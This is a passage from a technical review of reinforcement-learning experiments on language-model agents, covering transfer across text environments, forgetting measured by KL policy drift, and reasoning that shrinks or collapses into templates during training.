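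This argument concerns memory, and the experiments did not involve language models. An agent with reasoning off can also go through options in order if its prompt includes what it has already tried. Liu and colleagues' prompts include this for recent turns. Written reasoning could make the task easier by letting the agent note what it has ruled out and what it should try next, but in Liu and colleagues' runs the agent couldn't reread its earlier reasoning.

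ALFWorld also differs from the guessing game in that even a well-trained agent will often open an empty drawer. Agents trained there therefore practise recovering from wrong guesses, whether or not they reason. But this may not carry over to other kinds of search. In an example from Xi and colleagues, an agent trained in ALFWorld failed to find an answer in SearchQA and kept submitting almost the same query. An agent trained in SearchQA also failed at first, but then made its queries more specific and found the answer. Both agents wrote reasoning, but the first had apparently not learned in ALFWorld how to refine a query.

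### Does reasoning help agents try more options?

An agent can recover from a wrong guess only if it tries something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* and a paper on ALFWorld and WebShop reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning helps agents try alternatives during training.

Schmied and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model on bandits with 10 buttons, with and without reasoning. After training without reasoning, the model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Raising the limit during training from 256 to 512 tokens per turn brought the 2-billion-parameter model level with the trained 9-billion-parameter model. The team tested the agents only on new bandits of the same kind and left transfer to different environments for future work.

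When Schmied and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model to imitate a near-optimal algorithm, it performed about as well as the algorithm both with and without reasoning. The model could therefore represent a good policy that acts without reasoning, but it needed reasoning to discover one by trial and error.

In *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in ALFWorld and WebShop. They compared supervised finetuning (SFT) with three reinforcement learning methods: GRPO, its variant DAPO, and PPO. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in the training environment.

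| Model and method | ALFWorld, reasoning on | ALFWorld, reasoning off | WebShop, reasoning on | WebShop, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, SFT | 39.7 | 19.9 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 83.6 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| 1.5B, DAPO | 70.5 | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| 1.5B, PPO | 64.6 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 63.8 | 46.4 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.1 | 72.9 |
| 7B, DAPO | 78.7 | 83.2 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
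| 7B, PPO | 80.4 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 67.4 |

Switching reasoning off improved performance in all eight comparisons with GRPO and DAPO, but in only one of four with PPO. With supervised finetuning, it always made performance worse. Liu and colleagues also used GRPO but found no clear in-domain pattern, so the algorithm alone does not determine the outcome.

Zhang and Zhang attribute their result to "exploration contraction", meaning that reasoning makes the agent try fewer actions and settle on a policy too early. They use entropy to measure the model's uncertainty about its action, with zero meaning that only one action is possible. In their ALFWorld runs, entropy was usually lower after the model had reasoned than when it acted directly.

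Lower entropy after reasoning doesn't necessarily mean less exploration. Suppose an agent writes "check the drawers" in half its attempts and "check the countertops" in the other half, and always does what it wrote. Its action entropy after reasoning is zero, but its attempts still vary. GRPO learns by comparing whole attempts, so the relevant measure is how much actions vary across all the reasoning the agent might write. Zhang and Zhang argue that different reasoning often leads to the same action, but low entropy after reasoning doesn't by itself show this.

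The same distinction may explain part of the conflict with the bandit results. An agent that tries every option in order can be certain of each action, so its entropy on each turn would be low even though it had tried a high share of the buttons. The two studies measured different things, and they also used different models and tasks.

Zhang and Zhang propose training agents in two stages. In the first, the agent learns to act and then explain its action, with extra randomness in its choice of action. In the second, it returns to reasoning before it acts. With this training, the smaller model solved 83% of ALFWorld tasks and 64% of WebShop tasks, and the larger one solved 86% and 69%. Both did better than in ordinary GRPO runs with reasoning, but GRPO runs without reasoning did about as well or, for the larger model in WebShop, better (72.9%). Restoring reasoning might still be worthwhile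 if it helped in new environments. They claim that it improves generalisation to unseen tasks, but report results only for the two environments in which the agents trained.

### From SearchQA to WebShop

Xi and colleagues report the best example of a skill transferring between environments. After training in SearchQA, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 7.67 points in WebShop, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 18.48, from 28.59 to 47.07.

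A published example shows how this may have happened. The untrained agent pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search box, got many irrelevant results and chose a product from the wrong category. The trained agent searched for the key details and bought the right item. Writing a good query is useful in both environments, although one returns passages of text and the other returns products.

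This satisfies the first part of the definition and provides some evidence for the second. But a single example does not show how often the trained agent wrote better queries, or how much of the gain came from them. Agents that had trained in other environments also improved in WebShop:

| Trained in | 3B, change in WebShop | 7B, change in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | +7.67 | +18.48 |
| TextCraft | −0.84 | +9.71 |
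| ALFWorld | +6.56 | +5.72 |
| BabyAI | +13.06 | −18.34 |

The 3-billion-parameter model gained more from training in BabyAI, which has no search engine, than from SearchQA, so better queries aren't needed to explain a gain of 7.67 points for that model. The case for better queries is stronger for the 7-billion-parameter model, which clearly gained most from SearchQA. But training in TextCraft gave it about half as large a gain, which can't have come from practice with a search engine.

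The 7-billion-parameter model also gained 13.33 points in BabyAI after SearchQA training, so it must have learned something besides writing queries. It may have become better at following instructions or at acting over several turns. But its score in ALFWorld fell from 26.56 to 16.75. The result is hard to describe as a general improvement in reasoning, since performance improved in two environments and worsened in a third.

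Adding SearchQA training to agents already trained in another environment gave similarly uneven results. The WebShop score of an agent trained in ALFWorld rose from 34.31 to 53.04, while the score of an agent trained in TextCraft rose only from 38.30 to 39.17. The TextCraft agent may have had less to gain because it had already learned some of what SearchQA teaches, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

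A simple test would be to let the trained agent write the queries and the untrained agent do everything else. If most of the gain remained, better queries would be the cause. Testing whether reasoning carried the skill would require a comparison with an agent trained in SearchQA without reasoning, because all of these agents reasoned during both training and testing. That agent would also have to write queries, and it might learn to write good ones directly.

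### Broad transfer from training in a sandbox

Gains were larger and more varied with LLM-in-Sandbox, a system first released in January 2026. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. The system lets a model work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it can run commands, edit files and use the internet. The researchers trained two models by reinforcement learning on general tasks based on documents such as encyclopedia articles, fiction and news. The documents were stored as files, so the models had to find the relevant ones before answering.

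The table shows scores for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, before and after this training. The model took each test both in the sandbox and in text-only mode, without a computer, except for software engineering, which requires one.

| Test | Sandbox, before | Sandbox, after | Text only, before | Text only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 53.3 | 46.0 | 51.0 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 30.3 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
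| Chemistry | 49.3 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 13.2 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 38.7 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Software engineering | 11.2 | 12.8 | – | – |

The model improved on every test in the sandbox, although the training tasks did not target any of these subjects. The tools were the same in training and testing, so some of the gain came from learning to use them. Before training, the model did worse at mathematics with a computer than without one, and it averaged 23.7 turns per task. After training, it averaged 7.0. On the text-only tests, where skill with the tools could not help, the gains ranged from zero to 5 points.

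Transfer was broad for the weaker model but uneven for the larger Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which already used the sandbox well. Its score on long documents rose by 12.2 points, while its other sandbox scores changed by between −2.3 and +3.0.

Cheng and colleagues also trained the models on the same kind of tasks without a sandbox. For the smaller model, sandbox training gave better text-only scores on five of the six tests. This model scored 53.3 in mathematics after sandbox training with the documents in files, but 37.7 after sandbox training with the documents in the prompt. At least for mathematics, it seems to have learned something from having to look for information that it did not learn from reading it in the prompt. Training with the documents in the prompt worked better for biomedicine and software engineering.

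These comparisons vary the environment and the location of the documents, but not whether the model reasons. They show that training with reasoning can improve an agent broadly, but they don't test whether training without it would help as much.

The team looked for a change in reasoning that might explain the text-only gains. After sandbox training, the smaller model used phrases such as "let's verify" 36.9 times per response, up from 20.2. The team thinks the model learned to check its work from sandbox feedback and kept doing so without a computer. However, counting phrases does not show whether the checks found any mistakes. The larger model gained 3.8 points in text-only mathematics while its count rose only from 0.77 to 0.88 per response, so more frequent checking is unlikely to explain its improvement.

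## Forgetting and policy drift as a rival explanation

Written reasoning might help an agent in new environments by reducing how much it forgets during training. Training changes weights that the agent also uses for other tasks, so learning to find knives can damage its ability to shop. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. If an agent trained with reasoning forgets less, it will keep more of the initial policy's abilities and score higher in WebShop, even if reasoning taught it no skill and prevented no brittle heuristic.

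This fits Liu and colleagues' scores well, because their agents almost never outperformed the initial policy and differed mainly in how much they lost. But "forgetting" only describes the loss, and doesn't explain why writing out reasoning would reduce it.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Scores in untrained environments | Longer training | Brief retraining where the score fell |
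|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle heuristics | No higher than the initial policy's, with losses where the rule applies but misleads | Losses grow while the rule is becoming more common | The score recovers once reward discourages the rule |
| Transferable skills | Higher than the initial policy's where the skill is useful | Gains grow while the skill is improving | The agent overtakes an initial policy that gets the same retraining |
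| Forgetting | No higher than the initial policy's, with losses even where no rule applies | Losses grow while the policy is still moving | The score recovers quickly if the ability survives in the weights, but does not overtake such an initial policy |

An agent that has learned brittle heuristics should get similar scores to one that has forgotten earlier skills, but only the first should also fail when its training rooms are rearranged. More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. For example, it might learn to search better but forget the shop's commands.

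WebShop suits a retraining test because the released Llama model took 20 steps of reinforcement learning to reach 34.4% there. V1 scored 0.8% on WebShop after ALFWorld training with reasoning off. If it returned to 34.4% after five steps of WebShop training, much of its shopping ability must have survived, whereas needing all 20 would mean it had no advantage over a model never trained on the task. A fair test would also retrain the released model with reasoning off, since its original 20 steps probably used reasoning.

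Liu and colleagues did not retrain their agents to see whether lost performance would return. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which language models recovered forgotten behaviour after a little retraining, or in response to a carefully chosen prompt. Xi and colleagues' BabyAI agent recovered its WebShop score after practice in SearchQA, which also suggests that an agent can retain an ability even when its score is low.

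### Measuring policy drift

Policy drift is the distance that training has moved a model's output probabilities from those of a reference model, here the initial policy π₀. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the actions *a* available in a situation *s*, it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(a | s) · log[π₀(a | s) / π(a | s)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it becomes large when the trained policy π rarely takes actions that π₀ often took. Suppose the initial policy goes to the drawers and the countertops half the time each, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.51, but swapping the two policies gives 0.37, so the order matters. GRPO's penalty puts the trained policy first, while most of the research on forgetting discussed below puts the initial policy first.

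### How reasoning could shield actions

With reasoning on, the policy produces reasoning *z* and an action *a*, with probability π(z | s) · π(a | s, z). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence over both together splits into two parts:

KL(π₀(z, a | s) ‖ π(z, a | s))
= Σ π₀(z, a | s) · {log[π₀(z | s) / π(z | s)] + log[π₀(a | s, z) / π(a | s, z)]}
= KL(π₀(z | s) ‖ π(z | s)) + E[KL(π₀(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s, z))]

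The expectation E is over reasoning drawn from the initial policy. Total drift is therefore the drift in reasoning plus the expected drift in actions given that reasoning.

The probability of the pair is also the probability of the action times the probability of the reasoning given the action. Splitting the divergence this way gives

total drift = KL(π₀(a | s) ‖ π(a | s)) + E[KL(π₀(z | s, a) ‖ π(z | s, a))]

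with the expectation now over the initial policy's actions. A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least as large as the drift in actions alone.

An invented example shows how this could protect an agent. The initial policy writes "check the drawers" in half its attempts and "check the countertops" in the other half, and 90% of the time it goes where it wrote. Training makes it write "check the drawers" in 90% of attempts, but it still goes where it wrote 90% of the time, so it goes to the drawers in 82% of attempts, up from 50%.

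| Part of the policy | Drift |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.51 |
| Actions given reasoning | 0 |
| Reasoning and actions together | 0.51 |
| Actions alone | 0.26 |

The agent's behaviour has changed a great deal, but it still turns thoughts into actions in exactly the same way. In a shop, it could still write "search for a tuxedo shirt" and type the matching query. With reasoning off, training can get from 50% to 82% only by changing the direct link from situation to action, which the agent also uses in the shop.

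For language agents, this is a hypothesis. The inequality compares total drift with action drift in a single agent, so it does not show that an agent changes its actions less with reasoning on than with reasoning off. Both may need to change their actions by the same amount to solve household tasks, and the agent that reasons has much more text that can drift. Training can also alter the link between reasoning and actions, and direct actions changed even in Liu, Wang and colleagues' reasoning agents. Drift in reasoning can also do harm, for example if the agent starts writing about drawers during a shopping task.

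### Drift outside the training environment

A drift measurement is an average over the situations sampled. During ALFWorld training, the sample contains household rooms and no shopping pages. If a policy were a lookup table, training could rewrite every entry for WebShop while the drift measured in ALFWorld stayed at zero. A neural network shares weights between situations, so a change in one usually affects others, but the ALFWorld average does not show by how much.

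Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on forgetting that uses drift on the old task instead. They study models that answer questions about images. If R₀ and R are the expected rewards on the old task before and after new training, then

|R₀ − R| ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the largest possible difference in reward between two responses to the same question, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and D is the mean drift per token on the old task. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, 100 tokens and a drift of 0.002 per token, the success rate can change by at most 32 percentage points. The limit is loose, and it holds only if D is measured on the old task.

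The team also trained models on a sequence of five kinds of task, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. A KL penalty on the current task did not prevent it and made new tasks harder to learn. Luo and colleagues conclude that drift on the current task can serve as a proxy for drift on an old one only if the tasks are similar enough. Liu and colleagues used this kind of penalty, with a weight of 0.01, in all their runs, but did not report how far their agents drifted in any environment.

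### Does drift predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that drift on the new task alone can predict forgetting well. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge and programming. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier ability, while supervised models lost much more for the same improvement on the new task. A curve based on drift alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

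Drift and forgetting were even more closely related in a toy experiment. A small network learned to recognise pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, even or odd. The team then trained it further on digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Drift on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Supervised finetuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the team chose the correct labels that required the least drift, so the protection did not come from reinforcement learning itself.

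Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why drift on a new task damages old abilities. Their result is a regularity in the models they tested, with no guarantee that it holds in general. A low benchmark score may reflect a formatting problem instead of a lost ability, so they also compared the networks' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised finetuning. Because this comparison does not depend on WebShop's commands, it would also be useful for an agent that fails there.

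*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker relationship. Its models include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from which V1 and V2 came. The table shows how many points this model gained on its training task and how many it lost on average on other tests, where a negative loss is a gain.

| Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
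| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the small losses under GRPO to the model learning from its own current attempts. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs. But the V1 agents also learned from their own attempts with GRPO and lost an average of 9.5 points in untrained environments. One possible reason is that household commands are further from the model's usual output than answers to questions are. In a simulation with simple probability distributions, the team found that reinforcement learning also causes forgetting when the target is far from the starting point.

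Across the models, methods and tasks the team tested, the correlation between drift and forgetting was only 0.52. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles drifted by 70.6 without any loss on other tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions drifted by only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points. Drift values are therefore hard to compare across tasks and models. Comparing the drift of an agent that writes 80 tokens of reasoning per turn with that of an agent that writes none could be just as misleading.

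A correlation also can't show that drift causes forgetting. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested whether it does by changing the reward. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B to classify images in ten successive tasks, each with 20 new classes. Equally correct attempts often differed greatly in their drift from the previous task's policy. The model forgot less when the team gave no reward to correct attempts with above-average drift, and more when they rewarded only those attempts.

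This is stronger evidence that drift matters, at least when tasks are similar. All ten tasks involved naming what an image shows, so they plausibly meet Luo and colleagues' condition for using drift on the current task. Household chores and online shopping have much less in common.

As the skills explanation would predict, an agent could also keep an old ability because new training exercises part of it, even if its policy drifts a long way. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), models trained on a sequence of reasoning tasks improved on a puzzle called jugs both before they trained on it and again during training on later tasks. The updates for different tasks tended to point in similar directions, which suggests that the tasks share some reasoning.

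### Forgetting with reasoning on and off

A search in early October 2026 found no study that measured KL drift in text agents trained with reasoning on and off. The shielding hypothesis therefore appears untested, and testing it would require some care.

Lou and colleagues average drift over all the tokens in an attempt, which makes attempts of different lengths comparable. But a long passage of barely changed reasoning can hide a large change in a six-token action. To test shielding, an experimenter would need to measure drift in the actions alone, in both ALFWorld and WebShop. With reasoning on, this means sampling many reasoning texts for each situation and averaging the action probabilities across them.

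An agent's score may also drop because it has trouble using an ability it still has. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that when hybrid models were trained with reasoning off, much of their improvement came from reasoning behaviour leaking into that mode. Training had therefore made an existing ability easier to use. Training an agent on bare commands might do the reverse and make its existing shopping ability harder to use.

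### Longer training

If specialisation involved a fixed trade-off, each point gained in the training environment would lower scores elsewhere by the same amount. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this by extending three training runs, all with reasoning on. The last column of the table shows how far each agent's total score in the untrained environments fell below the initial policy's.

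| Run | In-domain gain | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in Sokoban, 150 steps | 36.0 | 20.5 | 15.0 | trained | – | 24.7 |
| V1 in Sokoban, 300 steps | 67.9 | 19.2 | 15.8 | trained | – | 25.2 |
| V2 in Sokoban, 150 steps | 35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | trained | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| V2 in Sokoban, 300 steps | 68.4 | 17.5 | 36.9 | trained | 9.7 | 14.1 |
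| V2 in ScienceWorld, 150 steps | 20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | trained | 6.7 |
| V2 in ScienceWorld, 240 steps | 41.8 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 11.8 | trained | 12.0 |

At a fixed price, V1's loss after 300 steps in Sokoban would have been about 46.6 points, but it was only 25.2. V2's would have been 21.5 and was 14.1. Most of the damage had happened by step 150, although the agents went on to gain more than 30 further points in Sokoban. The ScienceWorld run comes much closer to a fixed price, with a predicted loss of 13.9 points and an actual loss of 12.0. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different in-domain gains for the longer runs: 64.5, 66.5 and 40.7.)

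The Sokoban results count against a simple trade-off between specialisation and transfer, but forgetting could still explain the losses. The policy may drift quickly at first, as the agent adopts the style and commands of its new environment, and then need only small changes to play better. Measuring drift at each checkpoint could test this. None of the longer runs had reasoning turned off, so they don't show whether reasoning slows the losses.

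Training could still fail after a plateau at 300 steps. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes agents that learn partly by following prompts for tasks they are not directly trained on. In every run, the model eventually became so bad at following these prompts that its training score collapsed to zero. Unlike GRPO, this method learns from data that the current policy did not produce, which may make forgetting more likely.

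### Supervised warm-up

V2's supervised warm-up covered every environment except Sokoban. Liu and colleagues compared how much V1 and V2 lost after the same reinforcement learning, again with reasoning on. The table shows the change in success as a percentage of each initial policy's score.

| Trained in | Tested in | In V2's warm-up data | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | yes | −56.4% | −11.2% |
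| Sokoban | ALFWorld | yes | −20.5% | −8.7% |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | yes | −68.6% | −53.5% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | yes | −58.1% | −22.4% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | no | +12.0% | −30.5% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | no | +2.4% | −36.2% |

V2 lost less than V1 in every environment its warm-up covered, but more in Sokoban. The ALFWorld-to-WebShop row uses scores of 10.8 and 17.8, but the paper's main table gives 15.2 and 30.5. With the main table's scores, V1 loses 55.8% and V2 loses 20.4%, so the advantage of the warm-up is larger.

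V2 lost only 4 to 5 points on Sokoban because it started at 14.1%. That was slightly above V1's 12.5%, so the warm-up did not leave V2 worse at Sokoban than V1. The warm-up may have made V2's Sokoban ability more vulnerable to later training, as the team suggests, but differences this small could also be partly due to chance.

The protection in WebShop came from very little data. V2 was trained on 32 examples per step for 100 steps, and one example in 23 came from WebShop, so it had about 140 shopping examples, including failed attempts. The team thinks exposure to how an environment works is enough to consolidate what a model knows about it.

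These results support forgetting as a cause of at least some of the losses. Training in Sokoban presumably teaches V1 and V2 similar rules and skills, so the rules alone don't explain why V1 lost five times as large a share of its shopping ability. How well established the ability was in the initial policy seems to matter too. But V1 and V2 differ in all their earlier training, and a stronger shopping ability might also make an agent less likely to apply a misleading rule.

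The warm-up's protection may also depend on reasoning. After ALFWorld training with reasoning off, V2 and V1 did about the same in WebShop (1.0% and 0.8%). If the warm-up examples included reasoning, they may have improved shopping mainly when reasoning is on.

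## Reasoning that is written but not used

Reasoning can prevent brittle heuristics or help skills transfer to a new environment only if it influences what the agent does. Enabling reasoning only guarantees that the agent writes text before it acts, and outcome reward reinforces the text in a successful attempt whether or not that text helped.

Reasoning can fail to guide actions in at least three ways. The agent may write less of it during training until almost none is left. It may come to write much the same reasoning whatever it sees. Or it may act against its reasoning, as when the largest Gemma2 model correctly worked out which button to press and then often pressed another.

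Reasoning can also be sensible and agree with the action but have no effect on it, because the agent would have done the same thing anyway. It is idle in this sense when π(a | s, z) is the same for every *z* the agent might write. An experimenter has to change the text and see whether the action changes, because reading the text can't reveal this.

### Reasoning that shrinks

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with reasoning on and off. In its bandit task, the agent chooses between two options named after professions, such as "Teacher" and "Engineer", one of which has higher risk and higher reward. In the reversed version, the names suggest the wrong payoffs. The table shows the average number of tokens per response.

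| Task | Reasoning | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | on | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Bandit | off | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Reversed bandit | on | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Reversed bandit | off | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Sokoban | on | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 |
| Sokoban | off | 68.6 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

The figures that the paper labels as reasoning length probably include the answer, since it also gives lengths for runs with reasoning off. Subtracting those lengths leaves about 5 tokens of reasoning in the bandit task after 200 steps, down from 53, and about 30 in Sokoban, down from 239. A larger share remained in the reversed bandit, about 18 of 56 tokens, perhaps because the misleading names made the task harder.

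The team attributes the decline to rewards that come late and depend only on success. Some attempts still earned high rewards even though their reasoning was incoherent or misdescribed the situation.

*RAGEN* also contains an earlier, much smaller version of Liu, Guan and colleagues' comparison. It used 256 tasks of each kind to test agents trained with and without reasoning.

| Trained in | Tested in | Reasoning on (%) | Reasoning off (%) |
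|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Bandit with new professions | 100.0 | 81.3 |
| Bandit | Reversed bandit | 67.6 | 56.3 |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Sokoban | Sokoban with a new vocabulary | 18.8 | 26.2 |
| Sokoban | Larger Sokoban | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Sokoban | FrozenLake | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Reasoning helped with new professions, but FrozenLake is the only test here in a different environment, and the two agents' results there differed by one game out of 256. If the Sokoban agent had only about 30 tokens of reasoning left, switching reasoning off removed little. The table does not include the initial policy's scores, so we can't tell from it whether either agent gained or lost ability in FrozenLake.

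An agent can also write less without reasoning much less at each step. After Xi and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on easy BabyAI tasks, its average output per attempt fell from 624.58 tokens to 160.60, a drop of 74%. Over the same training, the average number of turns fell from 10.76 to 4.19. The output per turn was therefore:

- before training: 624.58 / 10.76 ≈ 58 tokens;
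- after training: 160.60 / 4.19 ≈ 38 tokens.

That is a drop of only 34%. At 58 tokens per turn, 4.19 turns would have produced about 243 tokens, so having fewer turns accounts for 381 of the 464 tokens saved. If the shorter turns are counted first, having fewer turns accounts for 252 tokens, still more than half. These counts include commands as well as reasoning, so the reasoning per turn may have shrunk by somewhat more than a third.

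### Repetitive reasoning in 2025

*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a more obvious failure in LLaVA models, which read images as well as text. In the main task, Points24, the agent sees four playing cards and has to build a formula equal to 24, adding one number or operator at a time. During training with PPO, its reasoning quickly lost variety. At two checkpoints, in states that called for different moves, it wrote that it should append 10 to the formula and then did so.

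The team calls this thought collapse. The model's actions agreed with its reasoning, but neither depended on the cards. The collapse occurred in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and doubling the training to 30,000 steps did not eliminate it. It was rare in simpler card games, where a solution usually took fewer than five steps.

As a remedy, the team had GPT-4o correct the agent's reasoning at every step. The agent learned to imitate the corrected reasoning while reinforcement learning trained its actions. Success in Points24 rose from 3.0% to 17.5%, compared with 2.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In a version of ALFWorld with images but no text descriptions, the best checkpoints reached 17% with corrections and 4% without.

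These gains don't isolate the harm from thought collapse, because the corrections also taught the agent how to play. GPT-4o could run a program that found valid formulas, and imitating its corrections without reinforcement learning raised success to 11.0%. Wei and colleagues also did not train an agent without reasoning, so it is unclear whether collapsed reasoning is worse than none.

A month later, *RAGEN* reported a similar pattern, which it called the "Echo Trap". Early in training, agents in the bandit task reasoned in varied ways about what the professions implied, but later they repeated fixed phrases. The spread of rewards across attempts often narrowed before performance fell. In FrozenLake with PPO, for example, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90.

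### Template collapse

Repetition is easy to notice, but reasoning can remain varied and still ignore the situation. In April 2026, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, named this failure template collapse and proposed a way to detect it. They start from a standard identity in information theory:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z | X)

*X* is everything the model has read before it starts to reason, and *Z* is the reasoning it writes on that turn. The entropy H(Z) measures how much the reasoning varies overall, and H(Z | X) measures how much it varies when X stays the same. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about X.

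The last two quantities can each be high or low, which gives four regimes. The invented example below has four equally likely situations, with information measured in bits.

| Regime | What the agent writes | H(Z) | I(X;Z) | H(Z given X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | One of four sentences that it uses only in that situation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Compressed reasoning | A single sentence that it uses only in that situation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
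| Template collapse | One of four stock sentences that it uses in every situation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Low-entropy collapse | The same sentence in every situation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers often monitor H(Z | X) during training, but it doesn't distinguish diverse reasoning from template collapse, because it is 2 bits for both. In the team's training runs, mutual information fell well before success did, while H(Z | X) stayed high.

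Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so the team estimates it with a matching test. The model writes a reasoning text in response to one prompt in a batch. The test then uses only that model to calculate how probable the text would be as a response to each prompt in the batch. The match is correct if the text is most probable given its own prompt. Accuracy falls towards chance if the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompts. Chance is 1/64, or 1.56%, with 64 prompts, and would be 12.5% with eight, the usual number in the team's training batches.

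A related measure compares the text's probability under its own prompt with its average probability across all prompts. The team varied the strength of the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the filter described below. Across the runs, the rank correlation with task success was +0.39 for a standardised version of this measure, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures.

A correlation of 0.39 is only moderate, and the filter may account for part of it by raising both quantities. Separate runs with Qwen2.5-3B in Sokoban show how far the two quantities can diverge.

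| How the team selected training tasks | Peak success (%) | Matching accuracy at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 17 | 54 |
| By reward variance, default cut-off | 38 | 84 |
| By reward variance, another cut-off | 45 | 36 |
| By length of response | 16 | 91 |

The most successful run here had lower matching accuracy than the run without selection, and the run with the highest matching accuracy was the least successful. An agent can get a high matching score by copying details from its prompt, such as cabinet numbers, even if it ignores what it wrote. The paper distinguishes its measure from faithfulness, meaning whether reasoning reflects the real basis of a decision.

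### How low reward variance could erase differences

The RAGEN-2 team explains template collapse by comparing two influences on the weights. One is the reward for the task. For a task *x* with *G* attempts, its contribution to the update is

g_task = (1/G) · Σ (R − mean R) · ∇ log π(attempt | x)

The size of g_task is at most a constant times √Var(R | x), the standard deviation of the rewards, so it is zero when every attempt earns the same reward.

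The other influence is regularisation, meaning the KL penalty and an entropy bonus. These terms don't depend on reward, so they keep changing the weights when the attempts provide no useful comparison. Nothing then rewards the agent for reasoning differently about different tasks, but the entropy bonus still encourages varied wording. The team sorted tasks into six groups by reward variance and found that the task gradient grew with variance while the regularisation gradient stayed about the same.

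The explanation needs adjusting for GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within a group. A trivial difference in reward, such as the penalty for one invalid action, can therefore produce a strong but uninformative update. Such updates could also weaken the link between the situation and the agent's reasoning.

The role of the KL penalty is less clear. It pulls the agent towards a reference model whose reasoning normally responds to its prompt, so the penalty alone should not produce templates. When the team varied the penalty's strength, it mainly kept the policy near the reference model and did little to raise mutual information.

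To test the effect of reward variance directly, the team trained four agents in Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the tasks at every step.

| Tasks used for training | Success (%) | Mutual information measure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1 | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0 | 0.73 |

The paper describes both columns as falling steadily, but success is slightly higher in the last row than in the row above. The experiment supports the claim that low reward variance makes reasoning less dependent on the situation. It does not show that this weaker dependence caused the lower success, because the agent also learns little about how to act from tasks on which all attempts score alike.

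### The filter and its results

The proposed remedy is to skip tasks with low reward variance. At each step, the filter ranks the tasks by variance and keeps the highest until they account for 90% of the total variance. In one set of Sokoban runs, it kept an average of 3.2 of the eight tasks in each batch.

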